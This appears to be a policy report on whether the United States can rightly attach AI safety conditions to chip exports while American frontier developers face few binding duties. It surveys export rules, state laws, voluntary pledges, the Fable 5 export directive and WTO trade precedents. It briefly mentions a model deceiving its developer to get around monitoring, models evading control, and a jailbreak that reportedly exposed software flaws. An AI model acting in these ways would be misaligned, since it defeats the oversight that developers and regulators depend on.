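# Whether the United States can legitimately demand AI safety commitments abroad without binding frontier rules at home

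## What the charge says and what the United States asks of chip recipients

The United States regulates exports of the computer chips that companies use to train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments and companies in most of the world need these chips, so Washington can attach terms to their sale. Some researchers have proposed AI safety terms that would require foreign buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities, report on them, or keep training below a limit. Critics can reply that American developers have few such duties at home, and that the United States cannot rightly or credibly impose AI safety duties on foreigners that it does not impose on its own developers. This report calls that objection "the charge".

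A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Developers train one by feeding a program large quantities of data while an algorithm adjusts the program's numerical parameters, called model weights, until the outputs improve. Anyone with the finished weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Because nobody can be sure of a model's abilities before it exists, lawmakers usually identify frontier models by the number of computing operations used to train them. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Department of Commerce's export-control office, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A training run of that size occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months.

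Very few companies can make such chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the supply chain have a single supplier, and that these suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The Bureau also applies its rules to chips that foreign firms make with American technology. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, estimate that chips last three to five years and call the threat of cutting off future licenses Washington's strongest tool for enforcing a deal. A recipient, meaning a foreign government or company that obtains these chips or computing power that runs on them, may fill a data center today and still need American permission to replace its chips later. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, warns that China's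 advances in chips and cloud services could be shortening the time in which Washington can use this leverage.

An export license is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer. For chips, the exporter applies to the Bureau and names the destination, the quantity and the end user. The Bureau reviews the application under a stated policy that may favor approval or denial, and it can attach conditions the buyer must follow. It can also waive the application for favored buyers through a license exception.

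The conditions are of two kinds, which are easy to confuse. A security condition aims to keep chips or model weights away from an adversary, for instance by requiring the buyer to guard the site, screen its customers and let inspectors count the hardware. A safety condition aims to limit harm from the AI system itself. It might require the buyer to check whether a new model can help someone build a biological weapon, send the results to a regulator, or refrain from a training run above some size. As a rough test, if nothing ever leaked from a recipient, security conditions would be pointless there, but safety conditions would still matter because a well-guarded model can do plenty of harm.

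### The argument in four premises

Set out as an argument, the charge runs as follows:

1. The United States demands that recipients test their AI models, report on them or limit their training.
2. It imposes few comparable binding duties on its own developers.
3. No relevant difference between recipients and American developers justifies the gap.
4. A government that makes demands across such a gap lacks the standing to make them, or the credibility to make them work.

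If all four hold, Washington lacks standing or credibility when it sets safety conditions on chips.

A duty is binding if a law or an enforceable order imposes it, with a penalty for breach, so a company's pledge does not count. Standing is the moral entitlement to make a demand, which is separate from whether the demand is correct. A heavy smoker who tells his son to quit is right about cigarettes, whether or not he has the standing to say so. Credibility is the degree to which others believe that a demand is sincere and expect whoever makes it to keep to it and enforce it. Premise 4 therefore contains a moral claim and a claim about what other people believe, and either could be true without the other. Critics may also use the broader word "legitimacy", which can mean either the right to set terms for others or only others' belief that one has that right.

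The four-premise form of the charge is a reconstruction. The closest published argument comes from Belfield, who favors safety conditions. He expected critics of his own plan to repeat an old complaint about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it is arrogant overreach and sets up an "unfair divide" between states that are allowed to hold a dangerous capability and states that are not. He added that large chip importers without effective frontier regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, could resent the plan.

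Chavez reports a related complaint from partners of the United States, including allies, who objected to the January 2025 framework because Washington had restricted them without clearly explaining why. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, write from the viewpoint of states that depend on others for AI. Their main example is a June 2026 directive in which the Commerce Department told the developer Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

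These grievances concern hierarchy, unexplained decisions and dependence. None relies on premise 2, the claim about missing duties at home. The charge would still stand even if Washington explained every decision and never cut anyone off, so it needs a separate answer.

### What the export terms have required

Premise 1 is a factual claim, and little in the record since January 2025 supports it. The best evidence for it is the diffusion framework, which the Biden administration issued in its last days. The framework generally let buyers in eighteen partner economies, including Japan and Germany, obtain chips without a license once they certified that they would follow certain terms. China, the other countries under American arms embargoes, and Macau remained barred. Buyers everywhere else faced limits on quantity.

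By the conversion that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy use, a foreign company that agreed to the Bureau of Industry and Security's security measures and passed a review could have accumulated at most the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by 2027. (The H100 is a data-center chip from the American company Nvidia.) The same conversion puts the ordinary allocation for buyers without that approval near 50,000 for a whole country. The Bureau set the company ceiling about twelve months, or one model generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. The ceiling applied even to recipients that leaked nothing, so it was in effect a limit on foreign training as well as a security condition. American companies had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States to get the framework's broadest authorization, but the framework put no ceiling on what they built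 there.

It is less clear whether the ceiling was a *safety* condition. The Bureau wrote mostly about theft, diversion and keeping American technological leadership. It also expected the delay to leave time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop "safety mitigations" before the strongest ones spread. A government could seek a higher allocation for its country by offering national security assurances, which might double the figure. On balance, the ceiling looks like a measure to keep other countries slightly behind the United States, with safety as one of several reasons. A critic could fairly cite it as a partial instance of premise 1, though it fits the complaint about an unfair divide better than the complaint about missing duties at home.

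Exporters never had to comply with the ceilings. The compliance deadline was May 15, 2025, and on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Most of the text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when the Bureau formally removed it, including the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Older license requirements continued in the meantime. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that one of them covers chips bound for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever the chips go. This requirement is a security measure because it targets adversaries' companies.

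The Trump administration bargained country by country instead of using a general formula, starting with the Gulf. Chavez reports that under a preliminary agreement of May 2025, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, the country's leading AI company, which has close ties to its government, and the rest to American firms operating there. The expected license terms ruled out Chinese technology and personnel and required logging, auditability and American inspection rights. Chavez lists much the same terms for Saudi Arabia. A 2024 partnership between Microsoft and G42 provides for a compliance committee meant to meet quarterly, financial penalties and arbitration in London. The known purposes of this elaborate system are to enforce export law, raise security standards and keep Chinese customers out.

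The first large approvals came in November 2025, when the Commerce Department cleared sales of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. It made the sales conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which a January 2026 memo from the Middle East Institute urged it to publish. The word "reporting" also appears in premise 1 and could mislead here, because a recipient can report where its chips are or what its models can do. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, who wanted tough deals, recommended regular reports on chip location and security measures, federal-grade cybersecurity, a break with Chinese investors and suppliers, and restrictions on Chinese customers who train advanced models remotely. Even they did not list model tests. Chavez adds that license conditions give Washington limited visibility into how recipients run their systems,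 and that it sees least of how they train models where the partner operates the data center. The unpublished Gulf terms could contain a safety duty, but nothing on the public record points to one.

Then, in July 2026, the administration dropped most of what it had been asking for. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the country into a group of favored destinations and let its government and approved companies receive chips without a license. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* identifies the approved Emirati companies as G42 and its affiliate Core42. To explain the change, the Bureau cited military partnership, help in the war with Iran, investment in the United States, and the UAE's controls against diversion, but did not mention model tests or training limits. Other companies that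 want the same status face a case-by-case review of American security and foreign policy interests, including the companies' records of compliance.

The UAE understood the bargain in the same way. Ata (2026), in *US eases export controls on UAE, elevates Emirates to trusted A:5 partner*, quotes an Emirati minister of state who credited the upgrade to the strength of his country's export-control and compliance framework. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) sharply criticizes the terms, under which G42 may now buy millions of chips and host frontier models without the security conditions placed on earlier shipments, while the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return. G42 and Core42 must still become U.S. companies by April 6, 2027 or reapply for their status. This one remaining safeguard would subject them only to the obligations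 that American companies already have.

The rule of November 19, 2026 tightened access again, this time to keep chips from being diverted. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent to these countries would end up elsewhere. The rule also closes a gap that had let Chinese firms rent chips they could not buy. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center, anywhere in the world, will provide significant computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. The threshold, which Morrison Foerster gives in the Bureau's unit of chip performance, is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold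 have 90 days to obtain a license.

The Bureau said it aimed to hinder those companies in training advanced models, so this restriction is also a training limit in a sense. But it excludes Chinese customers and sets no safety requirements for their models, and the Malaysian operator may train any model it likes on the chips it is allowed to have. The terms for sales to China itself also restrict access to chips without addressing model safety. To protect American supply, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register capped shipments of a given chip at half the volume sold for use in the United States. The rule also required buyers to screen their customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

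The November rule treats buyers unequally by nationality. A buyer in Malaysia with an American parent company is exempt from the new license requirement, subject to reporting by the exporter, while a Malaysian-owned buyer is not. This is a double standard about who can be trusted not to pass chips on, rather than about who must test a model.

### Proposals for safety conditions

Conditions that concern safety itself come from researchers, whose proposals differ considerably. Chavez's is the closest to existing practice. His framework would sort buyers partly by intended use, ask even trusted allies for safeguards such as attestations of civilian use, and require run-time monitoring of buyers whose own governments cannot credibly oversee them. It covers misuse by the recipient as well as leakage, but does not require safety tests.

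Belfield goes much further. His Secure Chips Agreement takes its design from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties may not export nuclear material to states outside the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A new International AI Agency would develop safeguards for frontier AI and monitor compliance. States in the agreement, which would regulate their own developers to the same standard, would then refuse large quantities of the best chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. The plan has four stages:

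- a registry with a unique identity for each advanced chip;
- a chain of custody, with random audits, that shows who is responsible for each chip;
- security features in the hardware, such as location checks;
- the withholding of chips from states outside the system.

Only the last stage involves safety. The first three could serve today's export controls unchanged, and Belfield presents them as a way to keep the last stage possible. He argues that states with frontier regulation would want to join so that a "compute haven", the AI counterpart of a tax haven, could not undercut them. To the objection that the agreement would antagonize China, he replies that present controls cut China off from advanced chips altogether, while the agreement would offer a way to regain access. That reply is fair for China but weaker for the UAE, which has been able to get its chips without a license since July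 2026 and would be trading that access for conditional access.

The phrase "safety-conditioned export framework" comes from *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), a paper by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District. Under its proposal, manufacturers would build tamper-resistant modules that outsiders can audit into their chips, and in return they would gain wider access to export markets. The modules would initially enforce three rules. Any training run above a set size would produce a signed record of the computing and hardware it used. The most capable models would run only on registered installations, to prevent secret copying. The chips would have to check in periodically with an oversight authority and would lose some of their capability if they failed to do so.

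None of these rules limits what a recipient may train, and none requires a test of the result. Gomes's starting rules include only one of the demands in premise 1, the one about reporting, and the rule against copying is closer to security. Regional bodies such as the African Union or Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, could host the authorities that verify compliance, so that rich countries would not be the only ones checking. Gomes concedes that chips already in use would run for years outside the system. Today's protected computing environments also work mainly on ordinary processors, which are too slow for the largest models.

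The charge therefore applies much more to proposals than to current practice. The terms that Washington has enforced since May 2025, so far as it has published them, concern diversion, customers, sites and supply. The one broad training limit it wrote into its rules lapsed without binding anyone. Premise 1 is thus mostly false as a description of current American policy, and a recipient who complained today of having to test its models for Washington would have little evidence for the complaint. But the charge would apply in full if the United States adopted something like Belfield's or Gomes's scheme for recipients without changing the rules for its own developers. How serious the objection would then be depends first on what obligations those developers already have.

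## Which duties bind American frontier developers today

Premise 2 is that the United States imposes few comparable binding duties on its own developers. American developers work under state statutes, federal orders, agreements and promises, which differ mainly in the consequences for a company that refuses to comply.

Only statutes and enforceable orders create binding duties in the sense used here. A company that breaks a statute can lose in court and pay a penalty, under a rule it could have read beforehand. A president's executive order instructs federal agencies and does not by itself oblige a private company to do anything. But Congress has given some agencies licensing powers, as with chip exports, and a company that goes ahead without a required license breaks the law. The company may not learn what the agency requires until it receives a letter from the agency. A contract binds a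 company only to terms it chose to accept. A public pledge is weaker still, since a company that abandons one loses some reputation and perhaps the goodwill of officials.

### The state statutes

Congress has passed no frontier AI statute, though several bills are pending, and three states have acted on their own. California was first with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Most of it has applied since January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review. The act's text, archived in AGORA's public collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and modification. The Bureau of Industry and Security used the same figure in its diffusion framework. Most of the duties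 fall on a "large frontier developer", one that had more than $500 million in combined revenue with its affiliates in the previous calendar year.

Those duties concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

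A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it protects its model weights. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, every three months by default, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

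This amounts to a duty to test, but no official chooses the tests or sets a pass mark, and the developer defines its own thresholds. California can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, but the act sets no minimum for how strict that framework must be. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, reports that in July 2025 legislators added a duty to retain a third-party evaluator, then removed it before the final text. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a dangerous model down completely. Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024, and none of the newer state bills that CSIS examined includes this requirement.

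SB 53's reporting duties are more exact. A developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Stolen model weights count only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, so if a foreign intelligence service copied an American company's best model without hurting anyone, the incident rule would not require the company to tell the state. Theft was one of the Bureau's main worries when it wrote the diffusion framework for foreign buyers.

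Only California's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The penalty applies only to large developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but they face no civil penalty under the act if they don't, so that duty is not binding.

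Enforcement of California's SB 53 may depend most on employees, because the act provides for no routine inspections and the state will often have to learn from insiders that a company has ignored its own safety framework. The act forbids developers to retaliate against staff responsible for managing safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. Those employees can sue over retaliation themselves, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

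New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Legislators originally wanted to cover models that exceeded 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that they replaced that test with California's definition of covered models. The required frameworks and transparency reports are also identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

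New York's act requires faster incident reporting and sets up more oversight. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act, and both the office and the attorney general will be able to enforce it against large developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The office can also write rules, so the requirements could become more detailed without new legislation. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

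Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. It was the third state law of this kind and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk match California's. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The penalties follow New York's scale, and only the attorney general can enforce them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

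The duties take effect in stages. From January 1, 2027, a large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois only if it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. From January 1, 2028, it must also publish and follow a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the findings. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. These are serious safeguards, but the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's framework and disclosure rules, so a developer with a poor framework could pass by following it.

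All of these are state laws, and the federal government, which sets export terms, has worked against them. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and legislative recommendations in March 2026 asked Congress to override them. SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law preempts it. A critic could therefore argue that the federal government deserves no credit for duties it has tried to abolish.

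That point is good evidence of what the federal government wants, but it matters less to a comparison of burdens. If G42 complained that it had to report incidents while OpenAI did not, it would be wrong, because California requires OpenAI to report them. It would make little difference to G42 that the requirement came from a state. Premise 2 should be clear about whether it counts state duties, because it is much stronger if it counts only federal ones.

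### Federal review and the companies' pledges

The Trump administration's interest in testing grew after April 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos on a restricted basis. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, on a possible order under which models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe". The executive order President Trump issued in June was much milder. It created a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their models before release.

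The order also set an August deadline for standardized benchmarks of new models' security risks, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Common benchmarks would let officials compare different companies' models and could later become the basis of a rule. But the order is voluntary, so no developer has to take the tests, and a bad score does not by itself stop a release.

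Most leading developers submit models for federal testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing center, made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before public release, after earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. CSIS's account, which runs to June 2026, does not list Meta. Under these agreements, people outside the company test its models, which SB 53 does not guarantee. The agreements are at best contractually binding, because no statute requires a developer to make one.

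The companies made broader promises on September 29, 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after meeting Trump at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (how closely a model's behavior matches its developers' intentions), and to give the staff who oversee models enough authority to stop those models from hacking other systems. They also agreed to outside evaluations and to review by an independent committee of the board. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing these commitments. Trump described them as "morally binding" and praised the developers for policing themselves.

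A breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, gives some reason to doubt that a promise of good internal controls is enough. Duball traces the push for the accord partly to this breach, over which OpenAI now faces a class action. He cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months earlier, and that its executives had pressed for faster testing. OpenAI had an agreement with CAISI during 2026 and was subject to SB 53. These facts don't prove that a stricter rule would have prevented the breach.

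On December 3, the administration and the signatories set deadlines for their commitments. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists SpaceX in place of xAI among the six companies. By December 31, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

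If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. The accord creates no binding duty by itself, but state law could make the audit pledge enforceable indirectly. SB 53 penalizes a large developer that fails to follow its published framework, so a company that wrote the pledge into its framework would be legally bound by it. The act also prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed to have been audited would probably face a penalty, though one that skipped the audit and said nothing might not.

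### The eighteen-day withdrawal

While asking for voluntary cooperation, the administration also used compulsion. The Commerce Department directive that is Woodward and Rogoyski's main example reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026. It barred foreign access to Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5, including by foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company withdrew both models worldwide within hours.

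The two sides gave sharply different accounts of the reason. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the department had given no details of its concern. The company understood the problem to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. It said the technique had exposed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order only after the company refused. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in its response had led to the controls.

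The department began easing the restrictions in late June, when it let named organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, as Tech Policy Press reported. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the license requirement altogether. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the standoff lasted 18 days. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to Anthropic's security commitments. Axios found it unclear what the company had changed, particularly about access by foreigners.

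The department's legal basis was uncertain. Export rules allow it to send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public consultation. They also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considered this framework plausible on its face but noted that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. A person who uses a model over the internet never receives its weights, which stay on the developer's servers. In January 2026, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it.

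Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that one provision cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet the order covered nearly every foreigner in the world. A deemed export also requires a "release" of technology, and the Bureau explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not count. The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay responds that the rules exclude the version of a program that a computer runs from deemed exports, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not turn access into a release. This argument against the order is strong for users but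 weaker for Anthropic employees who worked with the weights themselves, since handing over weights probably is a release of technology.

The episode complicates premise 2. Within hours of one letter, a company withdrew a product that, by its own figures, hundreds of millions of people could use. No state law is nearly as forceful. A defender of the United States can fairly point out that the government treated an American developer more harshly than it treated any chip recipient whose terms are public.

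Still, a power of this kind is not a safety duty, which would set out beforehand what a developer must do. Anthropic spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the American government, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and private organizations, but this did not protect it from the order. Even if Sacks's account is entirely right, other developers could not tell from the order how serious a jailbreak must be before they have to withdraw a model. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities. Anthropic was also in a separate dispute with the Pentagon at the time, and the secretary of defense publicly celebrated the order. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot easily tell a safety measure from a reprisal, which is a good reason for a standing rule whichever side was right about Fable. Anthropic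 itself argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

The order's wording also makes it a weaker precedent for domestic safety rules. It restricted foreigners' access, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreigners. A company with reliable nationality checks could have kept selling the same model to Americans without fixing the jailbreak. The order did not require Anthropic to run any tests or limit the training of its next model.

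### Whether a release now needs approval

After June, commentators began to describe the American system in incompatible ways. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* on December 4 that a bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Duball called the American approach self-regulatory in writing about the September accord. Axios had described an "ad hoc regulatory environment" in which the government's role before release was still unsettled.

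There is evidence for the first view. Lutnick wrote in June that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which is the language of a licensing authority. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers because the government had asked it to. Sobhan (2026) also reports that request in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor, and its lawyers could reasonably have treated a request from the same government as close to an instruction.

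But a general approval requirement would work differently. Anthropic launched Fable 5 without a license, and the department intervened afterwards. OpenAI received a request that it could lawfully have declined. Hashim and colleagues make their remark in a parenthesis about a pending bill and do not describe a procedure that every developer must follow. The June executive order, the only document that could have created such a procedure, made participation voluntary.

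No law requires approval before release, but the government can threaten an export order that a developer would be unwise to ignore. Developers whose models have strong cyber abilities are the most exposed. They have good reason to seek officials' consent first, and for some of their releases approval may well be necessary in practice. But the pressure applies only to who may use a finished model, so a company that kept a model in-house, or had not yet trained it, would have nothing to submit.

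### Testing, reporting and training compared

The table sets out the three demands named in premise 1 as they apply to American developers in December 2026.

| Duty | Source | Does it bind? | Who enforces it? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | California's SB 53, followed by New York in 2027 and Illinois in 2028; CAISI agreements; the Joint Commitment | The state laws bind large developers, but to tests of their own design. The agreements and the accord are voluntary. | State attorneys general, and in New York also the financial services office; nobody for the accord | California: up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million. Accord: none |
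| Report | SB 53 now, with the New York and Illinois laws phasing in from 2027 | Yes, for large developers | The same state authorities | The same state penalties |
| Restrict training | None. Illinois will require a filed statement and a fee from 2027, but no limit or approval | No | Nobody | None |

The gap is widest in training. No state or federal rule stops an American company from starting a training run of any size, and the coercion of June 2026 did not affect training. If Washington told a recipient to stay below a computing limit for safety reasons, it would impose a restriction that no American developer faces.

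The gap in testing is smaller, because American developers must carry out the assessments they have promised and the leading ones also let government evaluators examine their models. A recipient who had to pass tests that Washington designed could still object that American companies write their own tests and choose whether to undergo government evaluation.

For reporting, premise 2 is largely false if state law counts. California already requires large developers to report incidents, publish risk summaries and regularly update the state on internal risks, with fines for failure. Nothing on the public record requires G42 or Humain to report to Washington on what their models can do, so American developers currently have stricter safety reporting duties than these recipients. If only federal law counts, no standing rule requires American developers to do any of the three things California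 requires.

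## When unequal duties are justified

If Washington applied a scheme like Belfield's or Gomes's only to recipients, their duties would differ from those of American developers, and the difference would be greatest if the scheme limited training. Premise 3 is that no relevant difference between the two groups justifies their unequal duties. Governments routinely treat foreigners and citizens differently, often for good reasons, so testing the premise requires a standard for telling good reasons from bad ones.

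Trade law has a precise test for when unequal duties are justified. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), generally forbids export quotas and discrimination against foreign goods. Article XX lists exceptions. Paragraph (g) lets a government restrict trade to conserve an exhaustible natural resource if it also restricts production or consumption at home. The WTO's Appellate Body, its court of appeal for trade disputes, described this as a requirement of even-handedness, under which a government that restricts foreigners must impose a real restriction at home for the same purpose. The measure must then satisfy the opening clause of Article XX, which forbids disguised restrictions on trade and "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries where the same conditions prevail.

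The even-handedness standard applies here only by analogy. Chips are not a natural resource, and in a dispute the United States would probably defend its controls under the GATT's separate exception for essential security interests, which requires no matching restriction at home. A safety condition could therefore fail the standard and still be legal. The cases are useful because in each one a government claimed a respectable goal, put different burdens on foreigners and on its own people, and had to explain why.

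### Gasoline, shrimp and rare earths

In 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule to keep gasoline from becoming dirtier than it had been in 1990. It held domestic refiners that had operated for at least six months in 1990 to the quality of their own gasoline that year, but held most importers to a fixed baseline that approximated the American average. If a Texas refinery and a Venezuelan one had both made dirtier gasoline than average in 1990, the Texas refinery could keep selling gasoline that dirty, while importers of the Venezuelan gasoline had to meet the stricter average.

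Venezuela and Brazil challenged the rule and won. In its 1996 ruling, the WTO Appellate Body accepted that the rule met the basic requirement of even-handedness, because it also restricted domestic gasoline and the treaty does not demand identical treatment. Limits on imports alone would have been "naked discrimination". But the rule failed under the opening clause. The United States had argued that it could not easily verify records or enforce its law at foreign refineries. The Appellate Body agreed that this was difficult to some degree, but noted that governments routinely check foreign data in other areas of trade, and found no sign that the United States had seriously sought help from Venezuela and Brazil. American officials had also considered what the fixed baseline would cost domestic refiners but ignored what it would cost foreign ones.

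Congress had once denied funding for a change to the rule. The Appellate Body considered this irrelevant because the United States is responsible for the actions of both its legislature and its executive. By the same reasoning, an administration could not excuse a gap in domestic AI duties by pointing out that Congress has passed no frontier statute.

*US–Shrimp* concerned a 1989 American law to protect sea turtles, which can drown in shrimp nets. The law banned imports of shrimp caught with gear that could harm turtles, unless the exporting country was certified. To qualify, most countries had to require their trawlers to use turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape from the net. The United States had issued similar regulations for its own trawlers in 1987, backed by civil and criminal penalties, and had seized catches after egregious violations. Because of these domestic rules,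 the WTO Appellate Body found in 1998 that the import ban was even-handed in principle.

The United States still lost because of how it had applied the ban. It had required exporters to adopt essentially the American program, regardless of conditions in their own waters, and had negotiated seriously about turtles with countries in the Americas but not with the countries that brought the case. American lawyers argued that the goal of conservation could justify treating countries differently. The Appellate Body rejected this because that goal only brings a measure within paragraph (g), and the measure must then also pass the test in the opening clause. A defender of AI safety conditions would face the same difficulty, since safety is a reason to have the conditions but does not explain why only foreigners should bear them.

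The United States kept its shrimp import ban but changed the guidelines. It would now certify any foreign program "comparable in effectiveness" to its own, and it joined talks on a turtle agreement for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia. Malaysia objected that the United States was still imposing its own standards on others, but in 2001 the WTO Appellate Body upheld the revised policy. Under that ruling, a country may make access to its market depend on policies it chose unilaterally, and it must negotiate in good faith but need not reach an agreement. This is the best precedent for anyone who wants safety conditions on chips, because it allows a powerful country to change how others regulate by restricting access to something they want. However, the United States already had a binding rule in force for its own fleet when it won.

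In *China–Rare Earths*, the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's quotas on exports of rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum, which China defended as conservation. The case is closer to chip controls than the other two, because China was restricting exports of materials that foreign industries needed. China did cap extraction and production at home, but those caps limited supply for everyone, and no measure comparable to the export quotas limited Chinese buyers.

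The Office of the United States Trade Representative argued for a demanding standard in its *U.S. Appellee Submission* (2014). It wrote that the right to trade in limited resources comes with a "shared responsibility to bear the burden of conserving" them. It denied that a government could favor its own industry as long as it imposed some domestic restriction "greater than nothing", and argued that domestic and border restrictions had to correspond in structure.

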